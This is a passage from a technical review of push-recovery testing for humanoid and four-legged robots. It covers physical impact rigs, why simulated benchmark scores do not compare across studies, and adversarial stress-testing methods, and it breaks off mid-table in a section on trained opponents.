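The mass of the ram matters too, because a light, fast ram carries more kinetic energy than a heavy, slow one with the same momentum (E = p²/2m, where p is momentum and m is mass). Monteleone, Negrello and colleagues (2023), in *A method to benchmark the balance resilience of robots*, calibrated a motorised pendulum on a mock-up of a robot. They first described each impact by its energy and peak force, assuming that every contact lasted equally long, but the energy changed the duration of the contact and with it the peak force. They switched to energy and impulse, which they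 could set independently by changing the pendulum's length, mass and starting angle. They measured the impulse by comparing the pendulum's speed before and after contact, because they found the contact's duration difficult to define exactly.

A standard that specified only momentum would therefore let laboratories deliver quite different blows. The standard would also have to specify the ram's mass, the shape and padding of its face, and the height at which it strikes.

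The same problem affects a comparison in the Digit study. Weng and colleagues note that the robot's best result is close to the average momentum of an Olympic boxer's straight punch, 26.506 kg·m/s. *Biomechanics of the head for Olympic boxer punches to the face* (2005) measured 18 punches that seven boxers threw at the face of a crash-test dummy. The momentum figure is the product of the average hand speed, 9.14 m/s, and the average effective mass (how heavy the fist and the arm behind it act in the collision), 2.9 kilograms. The effective mass varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.0 kilograms. From these averages, a punch carries about 121 joules, compared with 54 joules for the ram, and the punches landed on a dummy's face instead of a padded torso. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the contact materials differ and offer the comparison mainly as a way to think about how safe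 is safe enough. It gives a rough sense of scale but doesn't show that Digit can withstand an Olympic punch.

### When a weaker blow knocks the robot over

With the partly learned controller, Digit recovered from a blow at 3.214 m/s and fell after one at 3.216 m/s. The operator can set the ram's speed only to within about 0.1 m/s, fifty times that difference, so the two blows were effectively the same. Something other than speed must also have affected whether Digit fell.

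The device's error can't explain the larger reversal with the manufacturer's controller, when Digit fell at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s. The study also mentions a blow at 4.26 m/s, but it describes the three blows inconsistently. The text reports two falls, neither at the highest speed, which would mean that Digit fell at 4.23 m/s, while the figures show it recovering. Either way, Digit survived a blow at least 0.34 m/s faster than one that made it fall.

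Weng and colleagues take this as the first evidence from a physical legged robot that a harder impact does not always have a worse outcome. That is true of individual blows, but it doesn't show that the *probability* of falling ever goes down as the blows get harder. If, hypothetically, Digit had a 40 per cent chance of falling at 3.89 m/s and a 50 per cent chance at 4.23 m/s, it would still fall at the lower speed and recover at the higher one in 20 per cent of pairs of blows at those speeds.

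Tests on Alter-Ego, a humanoid that balances on two wheels, support this explanation. In *Dysturbance*, Monteleone, Negrello and colleagues (2020) struck it with a pendulum from increasing heights. It never fell when the force stayed below about 500 newtons. Between 500 and 700 newtons it stayed up at least 60 per cent of the time, and above 700 newtons it fell at least 40 per cent of the time. Over a range of forces, then, the same push sometimes made the robot fall and sometimes didn't. Alter-Ego doesn't step, so gait phase can't be the reason. Monteleone and colleagues (2023) say that the outcome of a borderline case can depend, for example, on whether the robot is tilted forward or backward at impact.

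Gait phase could still matter for Digit, since a robot with one foot in the air has fewer ways to push back against the floor. Weng and colleagues recorded the phase at each blow using five categories, four with one foot on the ground (left or right, with the other rising or descending) and one with both feet down. Five phases and three controllers make 15 combinations, so the 36 blows average fewer than three per combination. That is too few to separate the effect of phase from chance. Weng and colleagues did not try to, because explaining the reversals was not their main concern.

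A larger experiment could deliver ten blows in each of five phases of the gait at five speeds. That would take 250 blows per controller, fewer than the 410 impacts that Alter-Ego received in 2023. It would be harder with a legged robot because the phase at impact is difficult to control. Falls are also expensive, though Alter-Ego has a built-in system that prevents damage when it falls.

The Digit study used only 9 to 14 blows per controller, spread over a range of speeds. It can show whether a controller fell after a particular blow, but it can't give the probability of a fall at any speed, and it is weak evidence for ranking the controllers. Because the pressure rose during the tests, the hardest blows always came after the robot had already taken a series of hits, so wear or a shift in calibration could be mistaken for an effect of momentum. Randomising the order would fix this but expose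 the robot to hard blows from the start.

In the Alter-Ego study, Monteleone and colleagues repeated every condition ten times for this reason. Even if a robot recovers all ten times, its true fall rate could be as high as about one in four, at 95 per cent confidence.

A repeatable device also doesn't guarantee repeatable results. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) ran an adapted version of the standard positioning test for industrial robots three times each on an arm and a G1 humanoid. The arm's average displacement was 0.017 millimetres each time, with hardly any variation. The humanoid's average and spread both changed noticeably between runs. Weng and colleagues attribute this partly to the robot and partly to the procedure, which was designed for arms. In a push test, an accurate ram removes one source of variation,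 and the tester has to account for the rest by repeating trials.

### Push rigs since the Digit study

No other laboratory appears to have published a replication of the Digit experiment. Most newer rigs use gravity, probably because a weight and a frame are cheaper than a pneumatic ram.

*FRASA* (2024) tests how a humanoid recovers its balance or gets up after a push. A 0.9-kilogram weight swings into the standing robot with an energy of 4 to 7.3 joules, a range that runs from mild disturbances to pushes certain to cause a fall. The weight stops on impact, so the robot receives all of its momentum, between about 2.7 and 3.6 kg·m/s. A cord then pulls the weight away so that it does not interfere with the recovery. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) also uses a weight on a rope, to take human input out of the push. Its proposed test defines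 the disturbance as a fixed force for a fixed time, the approach that Weng and colleagues criticise. To keep the set-up simple, its physical tests cover only a standing robot.

Chen and Weng describe a pendulum test that also follows ASTM's draft method for legged robots. A 500-gram steel ball always swings from the same height into a standing Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Even after a one-metre drop, such a ball would carry only about 2.2 kg·m/s of momentum, so this test is much gentler than Digit's. The robot's feet start in the same positions each time, but its controller holds the body slightly differently, so the ball strikes a slightly different spot.

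The test measures how far the robot has moved and turned once it is stable again, rather than counting falls. This gets more information from a small number of trials, because every push produces a measurement even if the robot stays upright. However, a small displacement after a light tap doesn't show how hard a push the robot can withstand, so a certification test would probably need to record both displacement and falls.

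Robots of different sizes also need different pushes. The RoboCup contest scores each push by how far back the pendulum was pulled and by its mass relative to the robot's. Monteleone and colleagues go further in their 2023 paper and scale their results to a medium-sized human. Their factor for force is

N = (m_r/m_h) · (d_r/d_h) · (h_h/h_r),

where m is mass, d the width of the base, h the height of the centre of mass, and the subscripts r and h stand for robot and human. It comes from the force needed to tip a rigid block over its edge: a heavy, wide block needs more and a tall one less. This is a sensible correction for a robot that stands still, but less convincing for one that can take a step, because stepping changes the base.

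### Pulls, moving floors and uneven ground

People also lean on robots, pull them and bump into them repeatedly. Monteleone and colleagues' 2023 pendulum has a motor, so it can apply slow and rhythmic pushes as well as impacts. For impacts, a clutch disconnects the motor to protect it from the shock, and a brake then stops the pendulum from swinging. The full test programme on Alter-Ego took 1,120 runs and about four days.

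For slow and rhythmic pushes, the operator chooses whether the machine follows a set force or a set movement, and robots react differently to the two. A machine that follows a force keeps pressing as the robot gives way, whereas one that follows a movement may lose contact. The hardware tests in *FORGE* (2026) include one disturbance of each kind, a 30-newton push on a humanoid's wrist and a 50-centimetre drag of its body. The robot recovered from both in the example recordings, but the paper gives no count of repeated trials, so the tests are closer to demonstrations than to a benchmark.

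A moving floor avoids the problem of hitting a moving target, because the robot is always in contact with the floor. *COMTEST Project* (2021) adapted this method from research on human balance for use in a humanoid test stand. Norton's slides illustrate ASTM's draft with both a moving surface and a linear impactor, which suggests that the committee has not limited itself to impacts.

A treadmill can make a disturbance repeatable while the robot walks. In *PushMimic* (2026), a G1 humanoid pushed a 10-kilogram box while walking on a treadmill at 0.6 m/s, as the slope rose from 0 to 12.6 degrees over 46 seconds. The experimenters ran the test to see whether the controller would adjust the robot's posture, but another laboratory could programme the same speed and slope to test a different robot. In a separate test, they changed the load by placing weights on the box by hand, which is much harder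 to repeat exactly.

Uneven ground has received less attention in these projects. The floor of Monteleone and colleagues' rig has evenly spaced holes for attaching obstacles, ramps or a treadmill, but they left tests on different terrain to future work. Pushing a robot while it crosses such terrain would be closer to real use, but foot placement would then also vary from one push to the next.

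## Why do results from different test suites not compare?

Most push tests of learned controllers take place in simulation, where a tester can repeat a push exactly and a fall damages nothing. The scores are still hard to compare because each research group chooses its own pushes, starting conditions and definition of success. *RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026) pushed the torso of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds, an impulse of 30 newton-seconds (N·s), and the robot recovered in 68 per cent of runs. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied 99 N·s to the same robot and reported success in 91.4 per cent of runs. The impulse in *ADP* was more than three times as large, but the two studies delivered the push differently and counted success differently, so their results don't show which controller is more robust.

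### Recent push tests side by side

Some tests don't start with the robot standing. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) pushed another Unitree humanoid, the H1-2, from five starting poses, including lying on its back. *HiFAR* (2025) applied a force of 50 to 300 newtons for 0.2 seconds to a humanoid, 0.8 seconds after it had started getting up from a fall. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) studied the fall itself, so they pushed a G1 very hard and measured the likely damage.

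In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pushed a G1 while it copied recorded human movements on seven types of terrain. Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025) tested a walking four-legged robot in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*.

| Study | Robot | Push | Impulse | Body part and direction | Starting motion | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | G1, 35 kg | 50–300 N for 0.1 s | 5–30 N·s | Torso, 8 directions | Standing | MuJoCo |
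| Poddar and colleagues | H1-2 | 0–500 N, duration not stated | Unknown | Various heights, 4 directions | Standing, squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying | MuJoCo, after training in Isaac Lab |
| Shi and colleagues | G1 | 350–750 N, duration not stated | Unknown | Head, torso or pelvis, 8 directions | Standing, or walking at 0.15–0.75 m/s | Isaac Gym |
| Wang and colleagues | G1 | 50–200 N for 0.2 s | 10–40 N·s | Pelvis, horizontal | Copying recorded movements | MJLab |
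| Lee and colleagues | G1, 33 kg (implied) | Instant velocity change of 1.5–4.5 m/s | 49.5–148.5 N·s | Base of the robot, 4 directions | Following a speed command | Not named |
| Spoljaric and colleagues | Four-legged robot | 50–300 N for 0.1 s | 5–30 N·s | Trunk, random horizontal | Walking at 0.3 m/s | MuJoCo-MJX |

Because the durations are missing, nobody can tell from the forces alone whether Shi and colleagues pushed the G1 harder than Lee and colleagues did. A force of 750 newtons delivers an impulse of 15 N·s if it lasts 0.02 seconds and 150 N·s if it lasts 0.2 seconds.

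### Converting a push into common units

For a constant force F lasting a time Δt, the impulse J and the velocity change Δv of a free body of mass m are

J = F · Δt and Δv = J/m.

Liu's hardest push, 300 N for 0.1 s, delivers an impulse of 30 N·s. That would change the velocity of a 35-kilogram body floating free of the ground by about 0.86 m/s.

Other studies use different units. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives the largest impulse that the two-legged robot Bolt withstood as a percentage of the robot's weight multiplied by one second. An impulse of 4 per cent in this unit changes a free body's velocity by 0.04 × 9.81, or about 0.39 m/s, whatever its mass. Liu's hardest push is about 8.7 per cent in the same unit. *iGPC* (2026) gives the velocity change directly, in bands from 1.5 to 3.0 m/s.

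The *capture point* gives a sense of what these velocities mean for balance. It is the place where a robot would have to step to come to rest. In a simple model that treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, its horizontal position is

ξ = p + v/√(g/h),

where p and v are the horizontal position and velocity of the centre of mass, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the G1's centre of mass is 0.7 metres up (an assumed figure), a velocity of 0.86 m/s requires a step of about 23 centimetres. The 3.0 m/s used by Lee and colleagues requires about 80 centimetres. That is a very long step for a robot 1.27 metres tall, so it would probably need several.

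The two pushes still differ in kind. Lee and colleagues changed the velocity of the robot's base instantly. In most simulators, this gives every part of the robot the same extra velocity, including a foot on the ground, and doesn't make the body rotate about its centre of mass. Friction at the foot then immediately absorbs some of the added momentum. A push on the torso acts at one place and over a period of time. Liu's controller chooses new joint targets 50 times a second, so it can respond about five times before a 0.1-second push ends.

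The height of the push matters because a horizontal impulse J applied at a distance d above the centre of mass adds angular momentum J · d. An impulse of 30 N·s applied 0.2 metres above the centre of mass adds 6 kg·m²/s, while the same impulse applied at the height of the centre of mass adds none. In the tests by Poddar and colleagues, the robot recovered most often from the lowest pushes and least often from the highest.

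For the same reasons, Liu's 30 N·s can't be compared with the momentum of a physical impactor. The ram that struck Digit carried a similar momentum, up to about 28 kg·m/s, but that figure leaves out any rebound. The robots were also built differently, and Digit was stepping when the ram hit it through foam, whereas Liu's G1 was standing. No single conversion factor accounts for rebound, point of contact, body height and gait.

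An average can also hide the effect of push direction. Spoljaric and colleagues found that their four-legged robot withstood pushes along its line of travel better than pushes from the side. In *LocoWM* (2026), a robot moving at 0.5 m/s with a load withstood sideways pushes better under every controller. Bolt coped best with pushes to its back and sides. A suite with mostly sideways pushes would therefore make the *LocoWM* robot look better and the four-legged robot look worse.

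The Bolt study also shows a weakness in reporting the largest impulse withstood. It spread more than 300 pushes across all directions, but one direction had too little data, which made the robot seem unusually strong or weak there. A robot that is pushed more times also has more chances to survive one very hard push by luck.

### What counts as recovery

The success rules differ as much as the pushes.

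| Study | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Liu | The robot never tilts more than 45° and is standing stably again within 10 seconds |
| Lee and colleagues | The torso does not touch anything, the base stays at least 0.30 m up, and the robot tilts no more than about 53° |
| Poddar and colleagues | The centre of mass rises above 0.85 m and stays there for at least a second, almost without vertical movement, with the torso within 72° of vertical |
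| Wang and colleagues | Within 5 seconds of the push, the robot is within 30° of its intended heading and 0.5 m/s of its intended velocity, and it stays so until the run ends |
| Spoljaric and colleagues | The robot does not fall and completes a 5-second walk |
| Shi and colleagues | No success rule; they measure contact forces, kinetic energy and joints hitting their limits |

Test suites define failure differently, so the same behavior can pass one and fail another. Suppose a robot drops to one knee after a push, gets up four seconds later and walks on 40 degrees off course. Lee and colleagues would count a success, and so would Liu if the robot never tilted too far. *iGPC* would count a fall if the knee pressed on the ground with more than 10 newtons for three control steps in a row. Wang and colleagues would count a failure because the robot went off course. In *LocoWM*, the result would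 depend on whether the robot had kept its load. Each rule suits some purpose, since a warehouse operator cares about the load, while a person standing next to the robot cares more about whether it falls.

Even similar definitions of success can produce very different scores. In 100 runs, a robot might fall in 10 and stagger for more than ten seconds in another 15. It would score 90 per cent if success means not falling and 75 per cent if it means returning to standing within ten seconds.

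When Wang and colleagues removed the instruction for which way the robot should face, their controller's recovery rate fell from 41.2 to 20.7 per cent, although the robot's joint angles followed the recorded movements almost as well as before. Many of the extra failures were probably robots facing the wrong way rather than falling, but the recovery rate counts both as failures. A reader who took 41.2 per cent as the share of pushes after which the robot stayed upright would probably underestimate its balance.

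The opposite mistake is easy to make with the H1-2, because the 93.4 per cent recovery rate in Poddar and colleagues' abstract comes from 10,000 trials of getting up from different poses. For pushes of 200 newtons, they report only that the rate stayed above 50 per cent when the robot started standing or squatting. They also let the robot fall and get up again, which Liu's tilt limit would normally rule out.

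Testers must also decide whether the robot may support itself on nearby objects. *Bracing for Impact* (2025) counts bracing with the arms as push recovery. In *iGPC*, a robot that could grab a rail fell in 17.2 per cent of runs at the strongest pushes, compared with 40.4 per cent for one that used only its legs. Liu's G1 recovered from all 300-newton pushes in a space with walls, but from 68 per cent of them on an open floor. Support from the walls may not explain all of that gain, because at 150 newtons the robot also recovered every time with the wall 1.4 metres away, farther than the robot is tall, compared with 85 per cent of the time in the open.

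Averages can mix several outcomes. Lee and colleagues report that their method shortens recovery time by 47.9 per cent compared with AMP, the best rival. But every fallen robot receives a fixed penalty time, so part of the improvement comes from fewer falls.

Their other headline figure is the largest impulse at which success stays above 80 per cent. They give it as 99 N·s for AMP, yet they also report that AMP succeeded in only 73.4 per cent of runs at 99 N·s. These figures can't both be right if they come from the same runs. If the threshold is one test step lower, at 82.5 N·s, their own method's advantage on this measure is 40 per cent, not the reported 16.7 per cent.

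Ranking controllers by damage can produce yet another order. Shi and colleagues compared an ordinary standing and walking controller with a trivial one that holds every joint at its default position. Once the robot was falling, the ordinary controller produced higher contact forces and struck the joint limits harder than the trivial one. So a controller that is good at staying up may still fall badly. Their specially trained controller had the lowest contact forces and kinetic energy, but the trivial one struck the joint limits least hard.

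### Stronger pushes and pushes seen in training

The range of forces can reverse a ranking even when everything else is the same. Spoljaric and colleagues compared six controllers for their four-legged robot, all trained with pushes of 50 to 150 newtons. One controller set a separate stiffness for each of the twelve joints, while another set three stiffness values, one each for the hips, thighs and knees.

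| Controller | Success below 150 N | Success below 300 N |
|---|---|---|
| Three stiffness values | 100% (best of six) | 81.6% (worst of six) |
| Twelve stiffness values | 98.7% (worst of six) | 90.4% (best of six) |

The right-hand column hides part of the difference because it includes the weaker pushes. If the forces were spread evenly from 50 to 300 newtons, success above 150 newtons would be about 69 per cent with three values and 85 per cent with twelve. The study does not give the number of runs, so the gap of 1.3 percentage points below 150 newtons could be chance, but the gap at higher forces is much larger. A suite that stopped at 150 newtons would have favoured the controller that did worst on pushes beyond its training.

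To judge such a result, a reader needs to know how the test pushes compare with the training pushes, and force alone can mislead here too. Liu's training forces (50 to 200 newtons) overlapped with the test forces (50 to 300 newtons), but each training push lasted only one control step, or 0.02 seconds. If that description of the training is accurate, every test push delivered more impulse (at least 5 N·s) than any training push (at most 4 N·s).

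Shi and colleagues ended training with forces of 150 to 850 newtons on the head, torso and pelvis, from any direction. Their test pushes, of 350 to 750 newtons on the same body parts, were within that range. The ordinary walking controller had no special training for falls, so its poor results are unsurprising. The comparison shows that the training works for pushes of this kind, but it is weaker evidence for a collision with a door or a fall down a staircase.

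Movements that a controller has never seen aren't always harder than those in its training set. Wang and colleagues' controller recovered from 41.2 per cent of pushes while copying movements from its training set and from 61.4 per cent while copying new ones. An earlier controller, UFO, also did better on the new movements, rising from 3.4 to 16.6 per cent. This suggests that the new set was easier. The training set includes sequences of falling and getting up, during which it is hard to keep to a heading and speed.

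Another rival controller, PMT, could be tested on only one movement from its training, because its developers had released no others. UFO and the new controller were tested on 40. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results on training movements are therefore not strictly matched, though all three controllers were tested on the same unseen movements.

### Differences between simulators

A simulator has to calculate how much a robot's foot and the floor give way on contact, how far the foot slides, and how quickly the contact absorbs energy. Different simulators use different approximations and default values, so a foot that grips in one may slip in another. When a robot is close to falling, that difference can determine whether it falls.

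Poddar and colleagues trained their controller in Isaac Lab and tested it in MuJoCo. They describe MuJoCo's default friction and damping as stricter and, in their experience, closer to the behaviour of real hardware. Testing in a second simulator helps detect a controller that has merely learned the quirks of the first. But they report push-recovery rates only in MuJoCo, so the study does not show how much changing the simulator alone affects the score. On the real robot, they saw rapid joint oscillations after recovery in three of ten trials and attributed them to a remaining difference in damping.

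Shi and colleagues also moved their controller to MuJoCo, whose physics they considered more accurate, but only to show how the robot falls. Their damage scores come from Isaac Gym. The choice of simulator matters more for these scores than for a count of falls, because peak contact force depends directly on how the simulator models a collision.

Scores can differ even when tests use the same simulator. Liu reports 85 per cent recovery from a 150-newton push in one MuJoCo experiment and 93.5 per cent in another, with 200 runs each under supposedly normal conditions. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

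In the second experiment, recovery fell to 75.5 per cent when the upper body was 25 per cent heavier, but rose to 99 per cent when Liu combined the extra weight with a slippery floor and a control delay. Liu suggests that several changes at once help the network identify its conditions. That could explain why recovery was higher with the combination than with the extra weight alone, but hardly why it was higher than under normal conditions. An unreported difference in the settings seems at least as likely an explanation.

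### What shared suites standardise

A shared suite avoids many of these problems by giving everyone the same simulated robot, tasks and scoring code, but the existing suites standardise different things. Safe-control-gym provides small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or flying a quadrotor, with safety limits and disturbances. Robust Gymnasium covers a wider set of reinforcement-learning tasks and can disturb the learner's observations, its actions or the environment.

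LIBERO-Plus tests robot arm controllers that act on written instructions and camera images. It varies the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, instruction wording and the arm's starting position, and adds sensor noise. A change in lighting can't be measured in newton-seconds, as a push can. A controller could do well in LIBERO-Plus and still drop an object when someone bumps the arm.

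None of the studies discussed here runs the same controllers through two suites, which would be the best way to test whether rankings change between suites. But Ghosh and colleagues show how much a ranking can change within a single suite, SPARK, which they used to test humanoid safety filters. They varied the number of obstacles around a simulated G1 and counted the time steps the robot spent in collision.

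| Safety filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

The ranking of the filters changes with the number of obstacles. Four filters tie for first place with five obstacles, the control barrier function is best with fifteen, and the sliding-mode filter is best with thirty. The potential-field filter is last with thirty obstacles, yet it had the fewest collision steps in a separate test that delayed the robot's information about obstacles. Someone who saw only the delay test might choose the filter that does worst with thirty obstacles.

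Three of the five filters spent fewer steps in collision with thirty obstacles than with fifteen, which suggests that the particular layout or chance strongly affected the results. The difference between 96 and 106 is too small to mean much. Full runs took several hours each, so Ghosh and colleagues could try only a few random seeds, and they advise against applying the results to all of SPARK.

Their scoring also shows that results can be wrongly compared even within a common suite. The main comparison ran for 5,000 time steps and the tests with noisy or delayed information ran for 2,000, so raw counts of collision steps from the two can't be compared. Counting steps also gives one long contact more weight than several brief ones, although a person nearby might disagree with that weighting.

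### What a report must state

For two results to be compared, each report needs to give at least the following:

- The robot's model, mass and height of its centre of mass, any load or padding, and the exact version of the controller.
- The force of the push over time, its direction, and where it acts relative to the centre of mass. For a physical device, this means the mass of the striking part and its speed before and after contact.
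- What the robot was doing, including its speed, the phase of its gait if known, the ground, and anything it could hold on to.
- The success rule with its time limit, and the number of falls as a separate figure.
- The simulator and its version, time step, friction and contact settings.
- The disturbances used in training, in the same units as the test.
- The number of runs and the result for each force and direction, as well as any average.

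Published tests already meet parts of this list. Chen and Weng state the diameter of the steel ball that struck their four-legged Go2 robot and the spacing of the robot's feet (25 by 40 centimetres). But they withhold the version of the robot's commercial software, so another laboratory repeating the test could not be sure it was testing the same controller.

Laboratories could also publish the robot's recorded height, tilt, heading and ground contacts for every run, so that anyone could apply a different success rule without repeating the experiment. Researchers could then score Lee and colleagues' runs by Liu's rule, which would remove one of the differences between the tests that produced 91.4 and 68 per cent. Removing the others would require giving both controllers the same pushes.

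## How are adversarial tests generated?

An adversarial test has to find weaknesses that a fixed list of pushes would miss. A computer runs a scenario, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next disturbance. Nearly all of these searches run in simulation, because a single search can require thousands of falls.

Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals for such a search. Let x be the sequence of disturbances in a run, p(x) its probability in actual use, and X the set of sequences that make the robot fail.

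| Goal | Objective |
|---|---|
| Falsification | Find any x in X |
| Most likely failure | Find the x in X with the largest p(x) |
| Failure probability | Add up p(x) over every x in X |

### A robot that overcorrects

A small invented example shows how the methods differ. A simulated humanoid receives three sideways pushes, half a second apart. Each push u changes its sideways velocity by −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 or 0.4 m/s, where positive numbers mean to the right. The controller overcorrects, so by the time of the next push the robot is swaying the other way at half the speed. Its velocity just after push number k is

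v(k) = u(k) − v(k−1)/2, with v(0) = 0,

and it falls if its speed ever exceeds 0.62 m/s. In normal use, u is 0 half the time. Each of the two 0.2 m/s pushes has a probability of 20 per cent, and each of the two 0.4 m/s pushes has a probability of 5 per cent.

Three full pushes to the right give the robot velocities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 m/s, so it stays up. If the pushes alternate right, left, right, the velocities are 0.4, −0.6 and 0.7 m/s, and it falls. A test that repeats the same push will miss this weakness.

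### Random and grid search

Grid search tries every combination, which here takes 5³ = 125 runs. Four of them end in a fall: (0.4, −0.4, 0.4), (0.2, −0.4, 0.4) and their mirror images. A complete grid meets all three goals. It lists the failures and shows that the milder sequence and its mirror image are the most likely, each with a probability of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. Adding the four probabilities gives the total probability of a fall, 1 in 800.

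Ten pushes would take almost ten million runs. Real pushes also vary continuously in strength, direction and timing, so a disturbance that causes a fall can lie between two grid points. Corso and colleagues describe measures of such gaps, including dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the space of disturbances that contains no tested point. Dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions.

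Random search draws sequences instead of trying them all. Drawing evenly from the 125 sequences produces a fall about once in 31 runs, while drawing each as often as it occurs in normal use produces one about once in 800. The second method is slower, but its share of falls directly estimates the failure probability. Importance sampling can estimate the same probability in fewer runs. In all these cases, the tester keeps the pushes plausible by choosing their range or probabilities.

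### Optimising a robustness score

Random search makes no use of near misses. An optimiser does, but it needs a graded score. Testers often write the safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as "the sideways speed never exceeds 0.62 m/s". A program can then compute the *robustness* of a run, which is the safety margin at its worst moment:

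ρ(x) = the smallest value of 0.62 − |v(k)| during the run.

A small positive ρ means a near miss, and a negative ρ means a fall. The objective is to find the sequence with the lowest ρ. A short search might go like this:

1. The optimiser tries (0.2, 0, 0). The top speed is 0.2 m/s, so ρ = 0.42.
2. It changes the second push to −0.4. The top speed rises to 0.5 m/s, and ρ drops to 0.12.
3. It changes the third push to 0.4. The top speed is now 0.65 m/s, ρ is −0.03, and the robot falls.

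Real searches are less direct. Some changes leave the score the same. For example, starting from (0.4, 0, 0), raising the third push to 0.2 has no effect because the worst moment is still the first push. Other searches reach a dead end, where every small change raises the score. Simulated annealing can escape from a dead end because it sometimes accepts such a change. It accepts a change that raises the score by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), so a larger β makes acceptance less likely. Evolutionary algorithms instead keep many sequences at once, combine the best ones and change some of them at random.

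When a score combines several quantities, one can dominate simply because its numbers are larger. If the requirement covers torso height in metres and tilt in degrees, for example, the tilt can dominate. The tester can rescale both, but must know the range of each.

Optimisers keep disturbances plausible by limiting each push. In a technique that Corso and colleagues call hit and run, the program picks a random direction in which to change the sequence of pushes, calculates how far it can go without breaking a limit, and chooses a point within that distance. Some driving tests instead penalise simulated road users for breaking traffic laws.

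If the search continues after the first fall, it ends at (0.4, −0.4, 0.4), where ρ is −0.08. This is the worst fall, but it is only a quarter as likely as the milder one. An optimiser returns one failure, plus any others it found along the way, but it does not return a probability.

This approach works with almost any simulator, since the program only has to submit a sequence of pushes and read a score. However, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of pushes. Path-planning methods reduce the amount of simulation by growing a tree of situations that the robot can reach, so that many runs share the same beginning. They need a simulator that can return exactly to an earlier situation, and they work poorly when behaviour is random.

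### Adaptive stress testing

A tester with enough freedom can almost always cause a failure. Another driver can swerve into an automated car's lane too late for the car to react, for example. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely failure. (This is a different team from the one behind *ADP*.)

They treat the test as a sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects the situation for the next one. At every step, the search program observes the state of the simulation, chooses a disturbance and receives a reward:

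- For each disturbance u in state s, the reward is log p(u | s), the logarithm of its probability.
- If the run ends in failure, the program receives a bonus of zero or more.
- If the run ends without failure, it loses d, the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing sequence with the highest total is the most likely one. In the pushed-robot example, with natural logarithms and no bonus, (0.2, −0.4, 0.4) scores −7.6 and (0.4, −0.4, 0.4) scores −9.0, so the method ranks the milder sequence higher.

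But a run without pushes scores −2.1 before the penalty. If the miss distance is the remaining margin of 0.62, the total is −2.7, and the search will converge on not pushing the robot. The bonus and the penalty together must exceed about 5.5 to prevent this.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a test of a neural network that moves a cart to balance a pole. The search applies an extra horizontal force at each time step, and a run counts as a failure if the pole tips too far or the cart travels too far. A run without failure incurs a penalty of 10,000 points plus 1,000 times its normalised distance from failure. The paper's general formula subtracts the log-probability of each force, which would reward unlikely forces. The method requires adding it, as Lee and colleagues do in their version.

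Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not see, so their search controlled the simulator's random seeds, the numbers that determine its random draws. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

1. Follow the existing branches of a tree of seeds, preferring those with high average rewards but giving a bonus to those rarely tried.
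2. Add a new seed at the end of the branch.
3. Finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards and update the averages along the branch.

The program stores the best sequence of seeds, so an engineer can replay the failure exactly. An extension runs two systems in parallel and searches for likely failures that occur in one but not the other. This would suit a developer who has retrained a robot controller and wants to know whether the robot falls under the new version in situations where it stayed upright under the old one.

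The probability model keeps these disturbances plausible, so a poor model produces misleading failures. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different moments are independent, which poorly describes a sustained push, such as a person leaning on a robot. They built their models for aircraft encounters, and a model of how people shove humanoids would involve much more guesswork.

The search outputs a single failure. Koren and colleagues argue that its likelihood is also an upper limit for every other failure. This is true only if the search has found the real maximum, and they acknowledge that the search can get stuck. The limit also gives little information about the total probability of failure. In the pushed-robot example, the most likely failure has a probability of 1 in 2,000, but the total probability is 1 in 800. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation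 of Black-Box Systems* (2023) proposes to estimate that total directly, collecting individual failures and the most likely one along the way.

### Training an opponent

Reinforcement learning can also train a test policy that reacts to the robot's current state. The objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ r(t),

where r(t) is the reward at step t for bringing the robot closer to failure, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Adaptive stress testing can use the same training methods. The difference is the reward, which for an opponent of this kind usually leaves out how likely the disturbances are.

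For the overcorrecting robot, training might produce the rule "push at full strength in the direction the robot is swaying". If an earlier push has sent the robot to the right at 0.4 m/s, this rule knocks it over in two pushes, whereas the fixed sequence (0.4, −0.4, 0.4) needs three.

Corso and colleagues note that reinforcement learning handles long runs and random behaviour well, and that it requires only a simulator that can restart and step forward. However, training can take a great many runs and may fail if the settings are slightly wrong.

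### Attacks on a four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained such opponents against controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their main target was a learned controller that ANYmal had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics contest in tunnels and caves, and that rarely failed in practice.

The opponent could disturb three inputs:

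| Input | Limit | Used on the real robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity commands | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways; 0.5 rad/s turning | Yes |
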